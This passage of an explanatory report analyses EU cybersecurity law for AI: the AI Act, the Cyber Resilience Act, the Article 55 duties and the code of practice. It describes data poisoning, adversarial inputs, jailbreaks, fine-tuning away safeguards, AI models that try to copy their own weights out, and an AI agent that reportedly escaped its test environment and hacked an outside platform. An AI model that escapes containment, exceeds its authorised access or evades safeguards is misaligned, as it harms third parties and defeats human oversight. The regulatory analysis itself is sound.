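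The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to make the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity consistent with each other, which should help providers test for accidents and attacks together. CEN and CENELEC also plan a guide, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, to explain how the standards relate to each other and to the Act. The guide will contain no requirements and create no presumption of conformity.

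### Who can see the drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied that the drafting committee's online platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. A headcount may understate companies' influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting while a charity may have only one volunteer.

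The Commission also argued that a draft does not become part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no general right to see minutes and working papers. A 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice supports public access to the standard itself once it has been cited. A researcher could then read the acceptance criteria for free, but might never learn who proposed a lenient one.

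The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reported that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more open.

### After the public enquiry

The German enquiry on prEN 18282 closed on 15 July 2026, a day after the Lithuanian one. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced how the national bodies voted or what changes they requested. The Lithuanian listing of CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows a later formal vote, though the faster procedure might let the drafters skip it.

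A catalogue entry made before the enquiry ended gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission then acted as quickly as it did on the quality management standard, a reference could appear in the Official Journal around the end of March. That would give providers of Annex III systems about eight months to apply the standard before their duties begin on 2 December 2027. But the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so a longer delay might require another extension.

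If the standard came too late or was inadequate, the Commission could write "common specifications", its own detailed rules with a similar legal effect. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards did not satisfy the Act. It could also issue guidance, which would help providers but would not create a presumption of conformity.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to standard-setting in general. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and allow interim results to support conformity. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027, it will have taken less than four years from the first request. That would be faster than the four-year average the Commission is now aiming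 for, which suggests that the original deadline of under two years was never realistic.

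## How the AI Act connects to the Cyber Resilience Act and other security law

The draft AI standard leaves passwords, servers and other conventional security to existing rules. For many products, the most important of these will be the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA. A manufacturer that complies with the CRA can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it shows that the product is protected to the level Article 15 requires.

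### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The CRA covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It also covers cloud services that such a product needs in order to work, such as the manufacturer's server that lets a phone open a smart lock.

Before selling such a product, the manufacturer must assess its security risks and design it to be secure enough for them. Where they are relevant to the product, specific requirements also apply, including:

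- no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale;
- secure default settings;
- protection against unauthorised access;
- protection of data, commands and programs against manipulation;
- resistance to denial-of-service attacks;
- a way to install security updates.

The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. It must keep a list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally supply security updates free of charge. This support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

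Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. If a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The reporting duty also covers products sold before it began, whereas the design requirements apply only from 11 December 2027.

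The first standard to support the CRA appeared on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its life, and more than 30 standards are in preparation. The Commission's examples include door locks, routers and password managers, but no AI products. As with the AI standards, a manufacturer gains a presumption of conformity only after the Official Journal has cited the standard.

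### How compliance can count for Article 15

Legislators planned the AI Act's connection to the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) before they had finished the CRA. Recital 77 of the AI Act, reproduced in the journal reprint *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, allows a provider to demonstrate its system's cybersecurity by meeting the CRA's requirements. Under the recital, the provider's risk assessment should also consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

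Article 12 of the CRA turned this into a binding rule. A high-risk AI system that falls under the CRA is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

- the product meets the CRA's design requirements;
- the manufacturer's processes meet its requirements for handling vulnerabilities;
- the EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product complies with the CRA, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

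The rule applies "without prejudice to the requirements relating to accuracy and robustness" (Springlex, *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, 2024), so a secure product can still breach Article 15 by making too many ordinary mistakes.

Under the third condition, a manufacturer that complies with the CRA must still demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. It avoids only a separate procedure and a second set of documents. The declaration is a short form, so the evidence has to be in the technical documentation behind it.

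In 2026 EU legislators repeated the rule in the AI Act through an amending regulation, which added a third paragraph to Article 42. High-risk systems that fall under the CRA and meet the three conditions in Article 12 of the CRA "shall be deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements" of Article 15 of the AI Act.

The idea came from the European Parliament, whose *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) proposed that such systems be "presumed to comply" as far as the CRA declaration covered the requirements. Parliament adopted the amendments on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The Council's position contained no equivalent provision, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The negotiators kept the link but replaced Parliament's wording with a reference to Article 12.

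The change mainly increased visibility, which Recital 19 of the amending regulation gives as its purpose. The recital also states that the relationship between the two laws "should not be affected". "Deemed" sounds stronger than "presumed", since an authority can normally rebut a presumption, but an authority can still argue that a product fails one of the three conditions and so is not deemed compliant.

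It is unclear whether a declaration can show compliance with only part of Article 15. Recital 19 suggests that it can, because it applies the rule "in so far as" the declaration covers the requirements. Article 12 seems to require the declaration to cover all of them. A declaration that covers only passwords and updates does not show compliance on data poisoning under either reading.

The new paragraph became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. It has little practical effect yet, because the Article 15 duty starts for Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, and Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for Article 12 of the CRA. Some providers will therefore have the Article 15 duty for nine days before the CRA rule applies. A provider launching a product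 in that period would be wise to prepare separate evidence for Article 15.

The two acts differ more on older products. The AI Act exempts existing types and models, but the CRA has no such exemption and covers new units of an old model. A device first sold in 2026 and still on sale in 2029 could therefore be exempt from Article 15 but subject to the CRA.

Many high-risk systems cannot use the link between the AI Act and the CRA because the CRA does not cover them. It excludes medical devices, so it would not cover the mole classifier if that were sold as a medical device. It also does not cover a loan model that a bank builds for its own use, because the bank has not put a product on the market. A CV-screening service that runs entirely on a website may also fall outside the CRA, which covers cloud services only as part of a product.

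### A safety component for an electricity grid

Suppose a company sells a device that stops power lines from overheating. Sensors along a line measure temperature, wind and current. A trained model uses the readings to estimate the temperature at the line's hottest point, and the device disconnects the line if the estimate exceeds 90 °C. The company's engineers can update the device over the internet.

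The device is a high-risk AI system because Annex III of the AI Act lists safety components used in the supply of electricity. It also falls under the CRA because it connects to a network. The table shows how the two laws deal with its weaknesses.

| Weakness | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory password that nobody changes | Secure default settings and access control | General duty to resist attacks |
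| Forged software update | Protection of programs and secure delivery of updates | General duty to resist attacks |
| Flood of requests that stops the device | Resistance to denial of service | General duty to resist attacks |
| False readings in the training data | General duty to match security to the risks | Named as data poisoning |
| Sensor readings chosen to fool the model | Protection against manipulated data, in some cases | Named as adversarial examples |
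| Sensor that becomes less accurate with age | Mostly outside the CRA | Robustness |

The company can assess the device without an outside body. The AI Act allows this for most Annex III systems, including those for critical infrastructure, and Article 12 of the CRA normally applies the AI Act's procedure to the CRA's requirements too.

The CRA makes an exception for products it classes as important or critical. The critical ones include smart meter gateways, which pass on data from electricity meters. If an important or critical product is also a high-risk AI system that its provider could otherwise assess alone, the CRA's own procedure applies to the CRA requirements and may involve an outside body. The exception dates from the Commission's draft, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), and keeps manufacturers from avoiding a strict security assessment by adding AI to a product.

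After the sale, one national authority supervises the device under both laws, because the CRA gives this job to the authorities that supervise high-risk systems under the AI Act. That authority would still be responsible if the company had built the device on its own general-purpose model, because the AI Office's responsibility for systems built this way does not cover critical infrastructure.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the sensor network and lowers three readings by 4 °C each. Every reading still looks plausible, but the model's estimate falls from 93 °C to 88 °C. The line stays on, overheats and fails, and a town loses power. Once all the rules apply, the company and the grid operator may have to send four reports.

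| Who reports | Law | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | CRA | National incident response team and ENISA, through one platform | 24 hours |
| Manufacturer, as provider | AI Act | National market surveillance authority | 2 days, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| Grid operator | NIS2 | National incident response team or other competent authority | 24 hours |
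| Grid operator, as deployer | AI Act | The provider first, then the market surveillance authority | Immediately, if the incident is serious |

The AI Act narrows the provider's reporting duty if another EU law already imposes an equivalent one. It is unclear whether the CRA's duty is equivalent. A CRA report covers a product's security, whereas an AI Act report covers the harm a system has caused, so the provider would be taking a risk by sending only the CRA report.

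Filing several reports on one blackout is a burden during an emergency, but the reports serve different purposes. An incident response team can warn other users of the device, while a market surveillance authority can order a recall. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including NIS2, which would let organisations send the same facts once.

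### Whether product security rules reach attacks on the model

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Both a factory-set password and a model's errors on slightly altered readings fit this definition. But the CRA's specific requirements suit ordinary software better than trained models.

One requirement of the CRA is to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Researchers know that adversarial examples can fool almost any image classifier, so a strict reading would keep most classifiers off the market. But the CRA counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. The manufacturer of the grid device would therefore need to test the whole system to find out whether anyone could realistically alter the right readings at the right time.

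The requirement to protect data against manipulation helps if an attacker changes readings on their way to the device, because digital signatures could reveal the change. But an attacker could instead cool a sensor with a fan. The sensor would correctly report its own temperature and the signature would be valid, yet the model would underestimate the heat in the line.

Data poisoning may happen before the product exists. If a contractor falsifies the readings used for training, the finished device can contain a backdoor even if it stores and transmits its own data correctly. The CRA's list of software components may not help, because it would show which libraries the device uses but not necessarily who recorded the training data.

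Security fixes can also be harder to separate from other changes in an AI model than in ordinary code. The CRA requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that customers can install a fix without accepting other changes. This is often possible when the fault is in a line of code. But retraining a model to resist one attack may also change its estimates in ordinary weather, so the grid operator would have to test the whole device again before installing the fix.

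In law, the CRA's general duty to match security to the risks fills these gaps. Under the CRA's recitals, as under recital 77 of the AI Act, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should consider poisoning and adversarial attacks when they assess those risks, so the duty covers both. But the CRA gives manufacturers much less help with these attacks than with passwords, because it has no equivalent of the list of attacks and measures in Article 15(5) of the AI Act.

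### One assessment or two

With a single assessment, the manufacturer would describe the device, network and attackers only once. This could also improve security. If one team studied only stolen passwords for the CRA and another studied only poisoning for the AI Act, both might miss how easily a stolen password can lead to poisoning. Parliament wanted the two laws aligned so that companies could apply them smoothly, and small manufacturers with one security engineer would gain the most.

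The risk is that manufacturers and authorities treat "deemed to comply" as a reason not to check further. A manufacturer could follow a general CRA standard, test the passwords and updates thoroughly, and write only one sentence about the model. In the grid example, no outside body would check the assessment before the sale. An authority might see that the CRA part of the declaration was in order and not examine the model until after a blackout.

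The third condition in Article 12 should prevent this if authorities take it seriously. They could ask for test results on poisoned data and manipulated readings before accepting that the declaration demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. For the grid device, one risk assessment with a separate part on the model makes sense. The manufacturer could use the AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, for that part once the standard is finished. This would still avoid most of the duplication, since only the tests specific to the model would be extra.

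### Security certificates

Article 42(2) of the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), offers another way to show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A high-risk system is presumed to meet those requirements if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under a Cybersecurity Act scheme whose reference has been published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers.

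The route is of limited use so far. The first scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, EUCC, certifies products such as chips and smart cards, and there appears to be no scheme designed for AI systems. A certificate for the chip inside the grid device would be useful evidence that an attacker cannot easily extract its keys, but it would provide little evidence about the temperature model.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act, partly because certification schemes had taken so long to develop. Under the proposal, ENISA would normally have 12 months to prepare a scheme. Organisations could also obtain certificates for their overall security. These might reassure an AI company's customers, but a company with well-protected offices and servers can still sell a model that is easy to fool.

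### Organisations that use AI

The CRA and Article 15 apply to products, whereas the NIS2 Directive (2022) applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. These organisations must manage the risks to their computer systems, whether they built or bought them, and report significant incidents. A hospital that uses the mole classifier may therefore have security duties under NIS2 even though the CRA does not cover the classifier.

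NIS2 requires organisations to consider the security of their suppliers, and it covers accidents as well as attacks. The grid operator would have to ask how the manufacturer protects its updates and what would happen if a storm destroyed half the sensors. The directive takes effect through national laws, so the details vary between countries. Some electricity companies must also follow an EU network code on the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows.

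The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For these firms, it replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and incident reporting. They must test their systems, keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and report major incidents. DORA is useful for the bank with the falsified loan files because it covers damage to the integrity of data and, unlike the CRA, applies to systems the bank built for itself.

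Neither NIS2 nor DORA lists poisoning or adversarial examples, so an organisation has to recognise them as risks to its own systems. The bank might pass an ordinary security test, in which specialists try to break into its network, while the contractor's employee kept using a valid password to alter files. Both laws can still limit the damage, because a well-prepared grid operator can run the line manually and a bank can return to human loan officers while someone repairs the model.

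### The transfer of machinery

In 2026, Parliament proposed moving every product law in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so that the requirements for AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products would come mainly through those products' own laws. It argued that applying two sets of rules at once created overlaps and unnecessary costs. The Council's position did not cover the subject, according to A&O Shearman. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed the final deal, which had been expected in late April. The negotiators agreed to move only machinery.

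The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including the duty to resist attacks, as well as the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the new requirements.

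The Machinery Regulation contains some security rules, which apply from January 2027. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. For example, if an industrial saw uses a camera and a model to detect hands, the rule would cover an attack that uses a printed pattern to prevent detection. It would cover theft of the model only if the theft led to physical danger.

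The transfer also complicates the link with the CRA. A networked saw still has to comply with the CRA, but Article 15 no longer applies to it directly, so its manufacturer gains nothing from being deemed to comply with Article 15. The Commission will have to decide whether CRA compliance should count towards the new machinery requirements instead.

The change could be smaller for products that remain in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the laws on those products already protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act, and which of the Act's requirements can therefore be limited. These could include parts of Article 15, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. For example, a rule on passwords in medical-device law would not by itself release the maker of the mole classifier from its duty to deal with altered photographs.

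## Security duties for the most capable general-purpose models

Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act protect finished products. The most capable general-purpose models also need protection before anyone builds a product on them, because a thief who copies one can use it for almost anything. Article 55 of the AI Act therefore imposes separate security duties on the providers of these models. These have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

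### How a model enters the regime

The rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, such as sorting CVs or protecting a power line, but the same general-purpose model can summarise a contract or look for a way into someone's server. A fault in such a model can also reach every product built on it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for these models. Legislators added them later in the negotiations, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount.

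The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. According to the Commission's *Recital 110* page, examples include major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors, and the risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

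operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Training the largest model in the 250-document poisoning study took roughly a five-hundredth of the threshold amount.

A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission. The provider can argue that the model's characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

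The threshold may now be too low. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computation, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

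In May 2026 the European Commission described the threshold as under review. It does not appear to have changed the figure since, so the presumption still applies. Raising the threshold would lift the presumption from models that are no longer unusual. But computation can also understate a model's danger, because better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with fewer operations. The Commission would have to find and designate dangerous models below the threshold one by one.

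### The four duties in Article 55

The text of Article 55(1), on the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page, requires providers to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
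- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

In adversarial testing, testers try to make the model do harm. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page calls for this testing in particular before a model's first release. Under the code of practice, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Where appropriate, they also get a version with as few safeguards as possible. A model that refuses a request may still have the dangerous knowledge, and someone may find a way around the refusal.

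For the second duty, every signatory of the code must examine four risks: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The provider sets capability levels for each risk, decides which safeguards each level requires, and may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable with a margin for error. As under Article 15, the company that wants to sell the product is the first to judge what is acceptable.

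The code's deadlines for reporting incidents resemble those for high-risk systems, with an extra one for security. A provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's parameters. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Article 55 does not list the attacks that the fourth duty covers. Recital 115, on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, names several threats:

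- accidental leaks, as when an engineer copies the model to an unprotected server;
- unauthorised releases, as when an employee posts it online;
- circumvention of safety measures, as when a user words a request so that the model gives an answer it should refuse;
- cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft.

Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" here include the attacks named in Article 15, such as data poisoning. But Article 15(5) mainly concerns attempts to change what a system does, whereas much of recital 115 is about keeping the model under the provider's control. Unlike theft of the mole classifier, which would mostly cost its maker money, theft of one of these models could endanger people who have never used it.

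### What a thief gains

Most users of a leading commercial model never receive its parameters, also called weights. They send requests to the provider's computers, where the provider can filter text, keep logs and block accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model elsewhere without these controls.

A thief who steals the weights also gets the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but can remove it with further training. Under the code of practice, providers should expect such "fine-tuning attacks". The thief could also use the weights, as with a copied image classifier, to find inputs that fool products built on the original model.

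A company can change a stolen password or withdraw a faulty model from the market, but it cannot retrieve a model file that a thief has copied and passed on. Releasing a safer version does not help, because the thief can keep using the old one.

The size of a model's weights gives defenders some time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the company limited the connection to one megabit per second, copying it would take about three months, and the security team would have a fair chance of noticing. This is the reason for limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, although the limit does not stop an employee from carrying them out on a disk.

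Running a model of that size also takes expensive hardware, so a casual hacker would get little use from a stolen copy. Well-funded thieves are the main concern, and they can also afford a more elaborate break-in.

### The code's security commitments

The Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. In Commitment 6 of that chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise enough protection to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release at an acceptable level.

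The provider must first write down a "Security Goal", which states which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover at least two groups. The first is outside attackers who do not work for a state. The glossary describes them as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack tools, but no initial access to the company. The second is insiders, including employees, spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems.

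The provider must also consider "other expected threat actors", given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. These could include a foreign intelligence service, which might spend far more than €1 million. But the code does not name states as attackers or set a level of protection against them. This is a serious weakness for the most valuable models, since states have the motive to steal them and the hardware to run them.

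Appendix 4 of the chapter sets out the measures.

| Area | Examples of required measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, filters for suspicious email, rules for portable drives, software updates |
| Weights in storage and use | A register of every copy, encryption, alerts when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device, restricted entry to data centres |
| Software with access to the weights | Access only for approved people and programs, checked at least every six months; security reviews; limits on output |
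| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models, checks of training data for tampering |
| Assurance | Simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, tests of staff integrity, monitoring for intruders |

Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. The appendix therefore also calls for "confidential computing" where appropriate. With this technique, the computer processes the weights in a protected part of its hardware that other software on the machine cannot read.

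A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. It can also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This flexibility makes sense for companies with very different computer systems, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that a provider has fallen short.

Providers do most of the checking themselves. The code requires independent security reviews if a provider's own expertise is inadequate, which the provider is the first to judge. The AI Office receives a report on each model that describes the Security Goal, all the defences and how they meet the goal. The public gets at most a summary, and the provider may leave out details that would help an attacker. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but it means outsiders have to rely heavily on the AI Office's ability to assess the full report.

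Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. As downloadable models improve, more providers can use the exemption. It is too broad in one respect, because it also covers checks for sabotaged training data, which help protect a model's own users from backdoors even when theft would do little harm. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a cautious provider would keep those checks.

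Recital 115 groups leaks, theft and circumvention of safety measures together under cybersecurity, but the code separates them. It covers leaks and theft in Commitment 6, on security, and circumvention, often called jailbreaking, in Commitment 5, on safety, which requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The exemption in Commitment 6 therefore does not affect a provider's duties on jailbreaks.

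### Signatories and other providers

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the full code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list. Many signatories are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk.

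Companies that have not signed the code still have all the Article 55 duties. Under the article's second paragraph, they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company could use its own security programme, for example, but would have to explain why it is good enough, whereas a signatory can point to the measures in the code. Signing alone proves little, since a signatory must also do what it promised.

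A harmonised standard would give providers that follow it a presumption of conformity. Until one exists, the code is the most detailed account of what the Commission will accept.

### No general duty of robustness

The robustness duty in Article 15(4) covers unintentional faults in high-risk systems, but Article 55 has no equivalent for models. For example, an update could cause a language model used in 200 companies' products to misread decimal commas, so that it sometimes treats "1,500 kg" as one and a half kilograms and sometimes as fifteen hundred. Nolte and colleagues point out that neither Article 55 nor its recitals address unintentional causes of unreliable performance, such as noisy data or inputs that differ from the training data.

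They suggest that the omission may have resulted from the difficult negotiations over general-purpose models. It can also reasonably be defended, because robustness depends on the task and the provider of a general-purpose model cannot know every task. A misplaced comma that hardly matters in a recipe could kill a patient if it appeared in a prescription. The company that builds a prescription system knows which errors are dangerous and can test for them. If the system is high-risk, Article 15 obliges the company to do so.

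That argument is weaker when the fault is in the model itself. Each of the 200 companies may have to discover the problem separately, and none of them can correct the original weights. Article 15 imposes no robustness duty on products outside the high-risk category, such as an ordinary chatbot.

The duty to mitigate systemic risks fills part of the gap. The code lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of these risks, so a provider should examine errors that could cause large-scale harm. A fault that disrupted hospitals in several countries might qualify, but one that caused thousands of small billing mistakes probably would not. A short provision requiring providers to test for common accidental failures and warn the companies that use their models would close much of the gap, and providers would not have to foresee every use.

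### "Adequate" and "appropriate"

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 55 requires an "adequate" one. In ordinary English, "adequate" can mean just good enough, and "appropriate" can mean right for the situation. Nolte and colleagues consider whether legislators wanted a lower standard for models. One possible reason for a lower standard is that a model with many uses faces a wider range of attacks, which makes its risks harder to assess than those of a product with a single use.

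But the difference largely disappears in translation. The French text of the Act uses "approprié" in both articles, the German "angemessen", the Spanish "adecuado" and the Italian "adeguato". All language versions of an EU law have equal authority, and courts compare them when one is unclear. Nothing in the French wording would give a provider reason to think that Article 55 is more lenient.

Recital 115 also uses both words in one sentence, calling for "adequate" technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The two words most likely mean the same thing. A lower standard would also be odd for models that legislators considered dangerous enough to need extra rules. The measures will still differ under a single standard, because the provider of a model that could help to design a weapon has to protect its weights far better than the maker of a CV-sorting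 program does.

### A model inside a high-risk system

The two sets of duties apply together when a company builds a high-risk system on one of these models. Under recital 114, the model provider's duties are the same whether it offers the model on its own or as part of a product. For a CV-screening system, the duties might be divided as follows.

| Event | Model provider (Article 55) | Provider of the screening system (Article 15) |
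|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights from the model company's server | Main responsibility | Should check whether the theft makes its system easier to attack |
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV | Should make the model's safeguards hard to circumvent | Main responsibility for the scores |
| A saboteur plants a backdoor before the model's release | Should protect the training data and the model | Should consider the risk of a poisoned component |
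| The screening company adapts the model with falsified CVs | Little control | Main responsibility |

The model provider's duties under Article 55 are limited to systemic risk. An applicant who wins one undeserved interview does not create a risk of that size, so the provider could fully comply even if the screening system remained easy to fool. Article 15 does not apply until December 2027, so until then only the model provider has duties under these two articles.

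The screening company depends on the model provider for information, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make the existing imbalance worse. One remedy is a complaint channel that the Commission has opened for companies that build on general-purpose models, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. They can use it if they believe a model provider has failed in its duties, including those on cybersecurity. A small firm may still hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot replace.

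### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can ultimately have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same as for a breach of Article 15.

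The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned the security and risks of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

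Two incidents in the summer made the security questions more urgent. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies requests for information. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post.

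Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that a test of an unreleased model falls outside the rules. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, and the code applies to a model's whole life. The argument has some merit for a model that never reaches the market, but much less for one already on sale.

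It is also unclear which duty would apply. The cybersecurity duty protects the provider's own model and infrastructure, but in both incidents the model broke into the systems of outside organisations. The duty to mitigate systemic risks seems a better fit, because the code expressly includes cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a recall under these powers.

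The quality of enforcement will depend partly on the AI Office's staff. A request for information can produce thousands of pages about encryption, access rights and simulated attacks, and someone at the office has to be able to judge from them whether a model is well protected. When the experts who led the drafting of the code's security chapter finished their work in 2025, they wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to pay technical specialists much more.

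## Attacks carried out with AI and the EU's 2026 response

ENISA's first reports on AI treated it mainly as something to protect. By 2025 the agency also described how criminals and foreign states used AI to attack ordinary computers and their users. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and EU authorities spent months in talks to get access. The Commission published an action plan in July, while the talks were still going on.

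### How attackers were using AI in 2025

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,875 incidents that affected the EU between July 2024 and June 2025. About 77% were DDoS attacks, which flood a website with requests from many computers at once. Political activists carried out most of these DDoS attacks. Another 18% of the incidents were intrusions.

The report's section on AI is titled "Predictable use of AI". Criminals used language models to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. They also used AI to imitate voices on the telephone and write malware. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used commercial chatbots mainly as research assistants, and one North Korean group used AI to invent convincing LinkedIn profiles.

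Attackers also hid malicious code in models on public repositories. But Boutemeur and colleagues concluded from the public evidence that people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. This is probably right, but the evidence is skewed towards that conclusion because recipients can see phishing emails, while a poisoned model can stay unnoticed for years.

The incident data have similar gaps. ENISA collected them mainly from open sources. Activists and ransomware gangs often announce their own attacks, but espionage usually comes to light six months to more than four years later.

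### Where the 80% figure came from

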